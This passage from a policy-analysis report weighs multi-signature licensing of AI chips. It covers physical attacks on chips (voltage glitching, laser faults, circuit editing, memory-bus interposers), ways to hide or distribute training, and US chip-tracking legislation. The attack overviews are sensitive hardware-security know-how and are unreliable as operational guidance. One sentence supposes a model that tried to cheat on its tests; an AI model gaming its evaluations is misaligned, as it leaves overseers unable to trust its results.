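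Open-source designs for this component, called a root of trust, already exist. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped start, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a smaller block designed to handle secure boot and attestation inside processors and GPUs. Its firmware can carry a signature from the chip's owner as well as the manufacturer's. For licensing, the second signature would have to come from the keyholders instead, because the check is meant to restrain the owner.

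Rival keyholders could inspect an open design, and Petrie and Aarne also propose comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. The proprietary firmware that the root of trust starts would still be closed, however. Attackers can also read an open design, and a published fix shows them the flaw in chips that haven't been patched, so operators have to install patches faster.

### Outside review

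Petrie recommends that auditors and security researchers with no ties to the chip maker test the licensing firmware, because the maker may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security. NVIDIA credits an outside researcher, Alex Matrosov, with reporting the DGX Spark flaw that INCIBE listed in August 2026.

Review is least disruptive before the first release, because no chips are waiting for a patch. After that, Petrie would pay researchers who report flaws privately. He suggests that chip makers fund these rewards, or that governments relax export controls on chips in which nobody finds a serious flaw. The rewards would have to compete with what a flaw is worth to smugglers. If a flaw unlocked 10,000 stolen chips worth $30,000 each, its finder could sell it to someone who stood to gain $300 million.

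## Fault injection and physical tampering

An owner who finds no flaw in a chip's firmware can still attack the hardware. Forging a license signature is computationally infeasible, but the chip stores the result of its signature check in a few transistors, and the owner has physical access to them. An attacker who changes that result from fail to pass needs no signing keys, so the attack works as well against a 5-of-5 rule as against a single regulator. Attackers can also practice in private on as many chips as they can afford to ruin.

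### What an attacker can do to a chip

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a running system. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), which tests a security extension for processors, distinguishes invasive attacks, which require costly preparation such as opening the chip's packaging, from non-invasive attacks, which are cheaper but less precise. Other physical attacks read information from a chip or change its circuits permanently.

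| Method | What the attacker does | What it threatens in a licensing design |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock fault | Briefly disturbs the power supply or clock signal so that a circuit makes an error | The signature check, the firmware check at startup, the usage allowance |
| Electromagnetic or laser fault | Aims a pulse at one part of the chip | The same checks, but one block at a time |
| Side-channel leakage | Measures power use, timing or radio emissions as the chip computes | Any secret key on the chip |
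| Circuit editing | Cuts or adds connections, typically with a focused ion beam | The wire that carries the yes or no, the stored public key, the counter |
| Probing of memory and buses | Reads or alters signals inside a chip or between chips | Secrets and counters, above all those stored outside the protected chip |

Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching as the most common physical attack on secure boot. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the supply voltage while the chip checks the firmware's signature. An unprotected chip may then accept the firmware. They also cite a low-budget laser attack on the RP2350, a microcontroller that its maker, Raspberry Pi, had invited hackers to break.

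Attackers can cause some faults without equipment. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists RowHammer, in which a program accesses memory so intensively that nearby bits flip, and attacks that misuse a chip's own voltage and frequency controls. Someone who only rents a chip could try these.

### Chips with no secret to steal

A chip that only checks signatures stores public keys, so it holds no secrets for a side-channel attack to extract. Ansari judges that well-funded groups could carry out such attacks on compact ECDSA circuits using commercial tools. That is a risk for a circuit that signs, but the calculations in Petrie's main security block involve only public numbers. Its power use could reveal at most when the check takes place, which would help an attacker time a glitch.

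Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block that includes constant-time arithmetic, random masking and glitch detectors. The first two mainly hide secrets, so the main block doesn't need them, but it would still need the detectors. Even if the detectors and other protections doubled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1% of an H100's transistors.

A side-channel attack could reveal secrets in other parts of a licensing scheme, namely the private keys that chips and guarantee processors use to sign their reports, and the secrets in Petrie's AES blocks.

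### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are protected areas of a processor designed to keep data secret even from whoever runs the computer. They encrypt what they write to main memory and sign attestation reports to prove that they are genuine. In 2025, two research teams published three attacks that let someone with physical access defeat this protection using an interposer, a small board placed between a memory module and its slot.

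| Attack | Target | Outcome | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | On Intel, reading and writing protected data; on AMD, adding a back door without detection | Installing an interposer |
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Reading protected data, including attestation keys | Installing an interposer |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Stealing attestation keys on Intel and signing keys on AMD | Installing an interposer and controlling the operating system |

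According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a major reason the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks work is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can learn to recognize values without decrypting them. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel changed the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

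Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. With a key stolen from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date, they could sign false reports for any computer. Without breaking the GPU, they also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU work with no protection.

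The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm all considered physical attacks outside their threat model after Battering RAM, which got around a recent AMD firmware fix for an earlier memory attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that position when such attacks reached DDR5 servers, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

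This position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own machines. SecurityWeek lists rogue employees, data center technicians and law enforcement among those who might have the necessary access there. But in licensing, the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, who has all the access the attacks require. Ansari quotes a RAND report as finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack."

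Some TEE users responded by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure locations. A regulator could use such a list for chips in inspected data centers, but the list would not help control a smuggled chip that no longer needs its licenses.

These attacks threaten designs that run the license check in a TEE on the server's main processor or keep the usage allowance in external memory. They do not defeat a signature check that takes place entirely inside an AI chip, and an interposer would be hard to fit to the chip's own memory, which is in the same package. The attacks also show why a licensing scheme should give every chip its own secrets. Chuang and colleagues took a key from one computer in the Secret Network, a blockchain system built on TEEs, and used it to get the master key that all its validators share. A regulator should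 be suspicious if one chip's key signs reports for a thousand chips.

Fault injection can still do things that eavesdropping on memory traffic can't. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which describes a software-only attack that steals the secret behind an AMD processor's attestation keys, notes that memory attacks generally require weaker capabilities than fault injection. A design that keeps everything on the chip therefore forces the attacker to use fault injection, which is harder.

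### From one chip to ten thousand

Petrie wants security blocks to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so an attack that unlocks one chip in a laboratory would not defeat that purpose. An attacker has a one-time cost to develop a method and a further cost for each chip. The cost per chip may be small if the license check happens in one place. For example, if a glitch works once in a hundred tries and each try takes ten seconds, starting a chip without a license takes about 17 minutes on average. A small board attached to each server could do this automatically.

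With many blocks, the attacker has to get past all of them. If each block fails independently with probability p, one attempt defeats k blocks with probability

pᵏ.

For p = 1% and k = 10, this is 10⁻²⁰, and Petrie proposes thousands of blocks. But the formula applies only if the attacker has to defeat all the blocks in the same attempt. In Petrie's design, a block that has wrongly accepted a license stays on until its allowance is used up, so the attacker can accumulate successes. If each voltage pulse gave each of 10,000 blocks an independent 1% chance of accepting a false license, there would be an even chance that all of them were on after about 950 pulses.

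Unlocking blocks one at a time with a laser would take longer. At 100 tries per block and one try per second, 10,000 blocks take a million seconds, or 11.6 days. If the allowance lasts for a day of work, the chip runs about one day in thirteen and occupies a laser bench the rest of the time. Shorter licenses therefore make this kind of attack less useful.

The other assumption is independence. All the blocks on a chip share a power supply, and many share a clock and a circuit layout. Suppose there is a probability c that a single disturbance or design flaw lets the attacker defeat every block at once. The chance of success becomes

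c + (1 − c) × pᵏ.

If each of k = 10 independent blocks has a p = 10% chance of failing, all of them fail together once in ten billion attempts. If there is also a c = 0.1% chance that a single fault defeats every block, the chance of total failure rises to about one in a thousand, ten million times higher, and adding more blocks does not lower it. A design flaw is worse than a fault pulse that succeeds by chance, because once found, the flaw can be exploited on every chip with that design.

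An attacker using circuit editing may know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it often enough. Ten thousand chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 100 million edits. At one minute per edit, which is optimistic for the attacker, that would take 190 years of machine time. A budget of a billion dollars would allow $10 per edit. Even if each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, only about one chip in 22,000 would have all its blocks defeated. The attack becomes easier if the attacker needs to defeat only a majority of the blocks, or can find one wire that serves many of them.

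Petrie adds that the most common ion-beam tools can't resolve features as small as those on leading AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper, so this protection may weaken.

### Randomized timing, glitch detectors and mixed designs

Petrie suggests that blocks perform their checks at random times, so that one pulse can't disrupt them all. If only one block in a hundred is at the vulnerable moment when a pulse arrives, p falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the attacker needs about a hundred times as many pulses. This slows the attack but doesn't stop it, and the attacker may also interfere with the source of the random times.

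Glitch detectors help more because they can undo an attacker's earlier successes. When a detector senses an abnormal supply voltage, it resets the block's allowance to zero. In the example above, if each detector caught nine pulses out of ten, only about one block in 900 would be on at any time, however long the attacker continued. An attacker who aimed at single blocks would set off fewer detectors.

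Telling an attack from ordinary operation is difficult. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that most research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and run at gigahertz speeds. If a sudden change in workload looked like a glitch, a detector could clear the allowance in the middle of a training run, and the owner would have to ask the keyholders for new licenses. Nobody seems to have published tests of such detectors on an AI accelerator.

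Mixing block designs helps the defender because a chip needs all its blocks, so the attacker has to defeat even the hardest design. However, the alternatives Petrie describes differ mainly in their cryptography and their source of nonces, so a glitch aimed at the final yes-or-no decision could work on all of them. Giving the same circuit several physical layouts, as Petrie suggests, would probably protect better against faults. So would redundant counters inside each block, because a single circuit edit would no longer be enough to defeat it.

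### Tamper-proof, tamper-evident and tamper-respondent

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* calls a device tamper-proof if tampering is impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. A device is tamper-resistant if tampering with it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, and tamper-respondent protection reacts to an attack, for example by deleting keys.

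The best enclosures on the market are tamper-respondent. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices rated level 4, the highest level in FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model. These enclosures protect small security processors, not chips that give off a kilowatt of heat.

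An enclosure that only erases secrets does little for a license check based on public keys, because the chip can run without any secrets. One solution is to make the chip depend on a secret by encrypting its firmware. The key comes from a physically unclonable function in the enclosure's wall, which derives it from tiny manufacturing variations, so drilling through the wall destroys the key. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, too slow to respond to some attacks, and that a single rogue employee of the chip maker could leak the unencrypted firmware to everyone.

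Alternatively, the enclosure could destroy the chip, but this makes false alarms expensive. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave a false alarm once in a thousand years on average, the owner would lose 100 chips a year. At $30,000 each, that is $3 million, a small share of a $3 billion investment. A cooling failure that set off thousands of sensors together would cause a much bigger loss.

Operators will also be reluctant to accept enclosures that nobody may open, because hardware fails often and needs repair. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

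Tamper-evident protection is simpler, and inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If an owner has tampered with 10,000 of 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 44 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has tampered with only 100, the inspector has to examine about 4,500 for the same chance. Inspection therefore suits Petrie's goal of preventing large-scale use.

Inspection works only if tampering leaves a mark and the inspector can choose from all the chips. A voltage glitch may leave the chip unchanged, so the evidence has to be on the enclosure. An owner can also keep altered chips from the inspector by reporting them as lost. Seals are imperfect too. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals could apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to do this to much of a data center unnoticed. They suggest adding continuous video, which data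 centers usually have already.

Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating. This standard is sound for verifying an agreement but weaker for a license that is supposed to stop a chip, because a government that has openly left the agreement won't let inspectors in.

### Thieves, covert projects and states

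A thief with a few hundred stolen chips is unlikely to have a laser laboratory. The danger is that if licensing relied on one firmware check, someone else could plausibly develop a voltage-glitching board and sell it. If the chips had thousands of blocks or a good enclosure, the thief would probably do better to sell them for parts. A few hundred chips are also far below the scale that Petrie is trying to prevent.

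The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 per chip, more than three times the $30,000 price assumed above. The project could buy chips on the black market and still have most of its money left for research. It would spend that money looking for a shared weakness, because finding a flaw that defeats every block costs the same whether the flaw unlocks one chip or a million.

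Such a project would have a precedent for large-scale hardware work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centers. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in the technical changes that let its cars pass emissions tests, so a deception of this kind can involve a fair number of people. A firmware check would probably not withstand a project with these resources. Security blocks might, if they have no common flaw, but nobody has built a chip to test this.

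Petrie and Aarne expect that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they find the cost per device hard to estimate. A state that openly broke an agreement could assign thousands of specialists to the problem. Ansari thinks that even a highly capable state could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. This is persuasive for circuit editing, but not for glitches that a machine can repeat. Physical protection would probably delay an open state effort rather than prevent it, and nobody can yet say for how long.

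Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states. A government that helps design the chips could also weaken them from the start. In Petrie and Aarne's example, it influences the enclosure's design so that a specific type of laser attack gets through. Every chip of that design would then have the weakness, at no extra cost per chip. Auditors who cut up a sample might miss it, because the growing complexity of chips makes hidden changes harder to detect, just as it makes security circuits harder for attackers to find.

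## Would several signatures stop one actor from using AI compute alone?

An m-of-n license rule depends on more than physical protection. The argument that it would stop one actor from running a dangerous AI workload alone has four premises.

1. Dangerous workloads need chips that run only with a license.
2. Those chips enforce the license even against an owner who has thousands of them.
3. The keyholders are independent, so no single actor controls m of them.
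4. The keyholders refuse dangerous workloads.

If all four premises are true, nobody acting alone can run a dangerous workload. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, even a perfect lock on new chips would not prevent a training run on old ones.

### Chips without a license check

Chip makers have already sold millions of AI chips without a license check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count by the research organization Epoch AI, which put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

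Petrie hoped to add licensing to some existing chips through a firmware update. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is more pessimistic, because an update works only on chips whose firmware already has certain features, and many types in use lack them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using makers' sales records to take a census of existing chips, then recalling some chips to add the missing hardware. A few multinational companies own most of the chips, so the census could cover most of them fairly easily, but nobody could rule out a secret government data center.

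New chips are easier to control. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips use. However, the license check has to be in every maker's chips. A government with its own factories could leave the check out, or join an agreement and later go back to making chips without it. Aarne and Petrie expect such an exit to be gradual enough for other states to react.

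### How small a data center can hide

An actor with unlicensed chips also has to avoid discovery. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of data centers of different sizes and the time each would need, at peak speed, to do the computation that Belfield estimated for GPT-4.

| H100-class chips | Power | What an observer sees from outside | Time to match GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
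| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 7.6 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 6.3 years |

An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data center above 10 MW in satellite pictures and missed all four below that size. Electricity records are little help in finding the smallest sites, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They concede that the 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

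### Training across many small sites

A developer could spread the training over many small data centers instead of hiding one large one. Chips in a data center normally exchange results after every training step, over links of 400 gigabits a second or more. With a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes and continue from the average. In theory, this works over an internet connection of 100 megabits a second.

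Rahman, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled what this would cost an actor who wanted to avoid registering its chips. The scenarios give each site at most the processing speed of 16 H100s, the strictest limit in any proposal Rahman found, and let training last up to two years. The last column below gives the computation an efficient run in one data center would need to produce an equally good model.

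| Size of the run | Sites | Hardware cost | Worth as much as a centralized run of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

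Scaling a training run from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 124 times as much but is worth only about three times as much computation. One reason is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes work. The other is that each small site can hold only a small model, which the developer has to train far longer than is efficient. Rahman concludes that hidden runs could match current leading models, but these figures make that doubtful at the largest sizes.

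The small runs are more believable than the large ones. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶, and Rahman's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The cost estimates also leave out buildings and staff. A network of thousands of sites needs many workers, any of whom could report it, so Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers.

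In Rahman's scenario, the actor avoids a rule about clusters. Per-chip licensing would stop such a run if every chip needed a license, because each chip checks its license regardless of the size of its site. But an actor could do the same with old chips that need no license. The 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the roughly one million chips that may be unaccounted for. DiLoCo can also mix types of hardware, so a developer could add old chips to licensed ones.

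### The falling cost of a dangerous model

Developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. Rahman cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation for pretraining, the largest stage of training, to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in three years. Rahman's model prices a slightly smaller run, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at $6.3 million of hardware across seven small sites. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the size above which a workload needs approval. Four proposed agreements already disagree about where to ban training outright, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before the tracking of new ones does.

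Aarne and Petrie reply that developers with the most chips also benefit from better methods, so they should stay ahead and can use their stronger systems for defense. This is a good answer to the fear that a small group might overtake everyone else, but it is less reassuring if a fixed level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to break into only one device to get a powerful model out of the protected system, and could then run it on old chips without anyone's approval. Requiring several signatures could therefore be most effective against the largest training runs, which need hundreds of thousands of chips for months, and least effective against the use of stolen or published models.

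### Enforcement, independence and judgment

The greatest threat to enforcement at scale is a single flaw in the firmware or circuit design, because it would unlock every chip that shares it. The keyholders are least independent when one actor can control something that several of them share, such as a government or signing software.

The remaining premise is that the keyholders refuse when they should. On chips that work as designed, cryptography enforces a refusal, but it can't help the keyholders decide what to refuse. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches for software weaknesses. A company protecting its own systems and a criminal attacking them might run the same computation.

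Requiring several approvals improves decisions only if the keyholders are good judges. Suppose that each of five keyholders mistakenly approves a dangerous run 10% of the time, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the group would approve fewer than 1% of such runs. If the danger were so hard to recognize that each keyholder approved 60% of dangerous runs, the group would approve 68%, more than a single keyholder would. If all five relied on the developer's own test results, their mistakes wouldn't be independent, and a misleading report could lead all five to approve a dangerous run.

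Guarantee processors could give the keyholders better evidence by signing a record of how the developer trained and tested a model. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a record could also make a government's warning easier to believe. Without one, if a government said that its model had tried to cheat on its tests, rivals might suspect a trick to slow them down. The chips themselves could also check compliance with a rule, such as one requiring developers to use a minimum amount of computation to supervise each model they deploy. This would avoid a case-by-case decision, but developers could use the required computation and still supervise the model poorly.

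### The case against an off-switch

Even if the premises held, a government might reasonably decide not to build the scheme. The keyholders' power to stop chips would attract saboteurs. If 20.2 million chips cost $30,000 each and lasted five years, a worldwide shutdown would waste about $330 million in hardware value per day, not counting the harm to hospitals and companies that rely on the chips. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker could cause a shutdown without stealing a key by disabling three of the five signing offices, and the chips would stop once they had used up their licenses.

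Keyholders could also extort others by threatening to withhold their signatures. Aarne and Petrie see some value in this leverage. They describe an arrangement in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI hardware. Lagging states could then press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. A leading state would probably see that as a reason not to join.

Chip owners may doubt that the mechanism does only what its makers claim. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A weakness in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot, because the science of enclosures is less developed than cryptography. Buyers who feared a back door would have a reason to choose chips without the license check. If they did, dangerous workloads would be less likely to need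 licensed chips.

The most serious objection is that the scheme could fail on one side only. If a state secretly found a flaw that freed its chips from the rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and the state might be able to block a fix by withholding its signature. In the worst case, the controls would give the cheating state an advantage it would not otherwise have.

In one example from Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs, cheating benefited the cheater only if it had more than a 74% chance of winning the AI race. A secret flaw that raised that chance from 55% to 85% would therefore make cheating worthwhile.

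If chips only report their workloads and never block them, a rival that detects cheating can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce. But it could also collapse quickly, because every party would have many chips ready for the work it had promised not to do. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but they don't find that plausible at present.

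### A guaranteed minimum of computation

To limit the harm from a lockdown or an abusive keyholder, Aarne and Petrie would guarantee every owner a minimum of computation. They would exempt previously approved workloads and small clusters with slow outside connections. They compare this guarantee to a bill of rights because it would also prevent the keyholders from suppressing small models everywhere.

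The guarantee would let an actor spread a training run over many exempt clusters, as in Rahman's scenario. The hardware cost would depend on the connection speed. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman estimates $31 million at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Rahman considers limits on internet service unworkable, because owners of such costly hardware can easily get faster connections and regulators can't check every customer.

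A guarantee processor could enforce the limit inside the sealed device, whatever connection the owner bought. But at 10 megabits a second, an honest user would need more than nine days to load a terabyte of data, so the exempt clusters would suit users with little data much better than researchers with large datasets.

To address distrust between two rival blocs, Aarne and Petrie propose that each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. The chip would run only if the two processors' outputs matched. Neither bloc could then use a back door in its own processor to approve forbidden work, but either could stop the chip by making its processor produce a different output.

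They would also have inspectors take apart one finished device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and for 10,000 altered devices it would be above 99.99%. This helps against changes made in the factory, but not against a flaw in the approved design.

Aarne and Petrie's broadest reply is that governments would adopt such a scheme only if they believed AI to be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and would then impose some control anyway. Shared control might then be more private and less open to abuse by one state. This is a good argument for having several keyholders instead of one, but a weaker argument for choosing shared control over inspections and reporting, which a government could require without giving anyone the power to stop chips.

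### Where Nvidia and governments stand

Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under US export rules. Nvidia denied its chips had back doors. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips do not and should not have kill switches, which he said would be a gift to hackers.

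US policymakers have concentrated on finding chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require chip makers to track advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies could use periodic on-site audits, which suit data centers without an internet connection.

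The bill would locate chips but not disable them, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, had wanted to go further. Before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that he planned to have regulators write rules to stop chips without a proper export license from starting up.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

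On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking chips' location and identity. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips counted by Epoch AI, a total that includes other makers' chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reported that the tool sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

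By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress had not passed it as of December 3. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

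These measures deal with where chips are, who may buy them and how to detect diversion, and none involves multi-party signing. The closest is the AI Overwatch Act, also in the Senate's defense bill, which would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules that the Commerce Department now makes alone. It would add a second institution to decisions about sales, but the chips themselves would not check for anyone's approval.

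Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. That would be much closer to the licensing Petrie and others propose, but neither Newsroom America nor Infobae mentions more than one signer.
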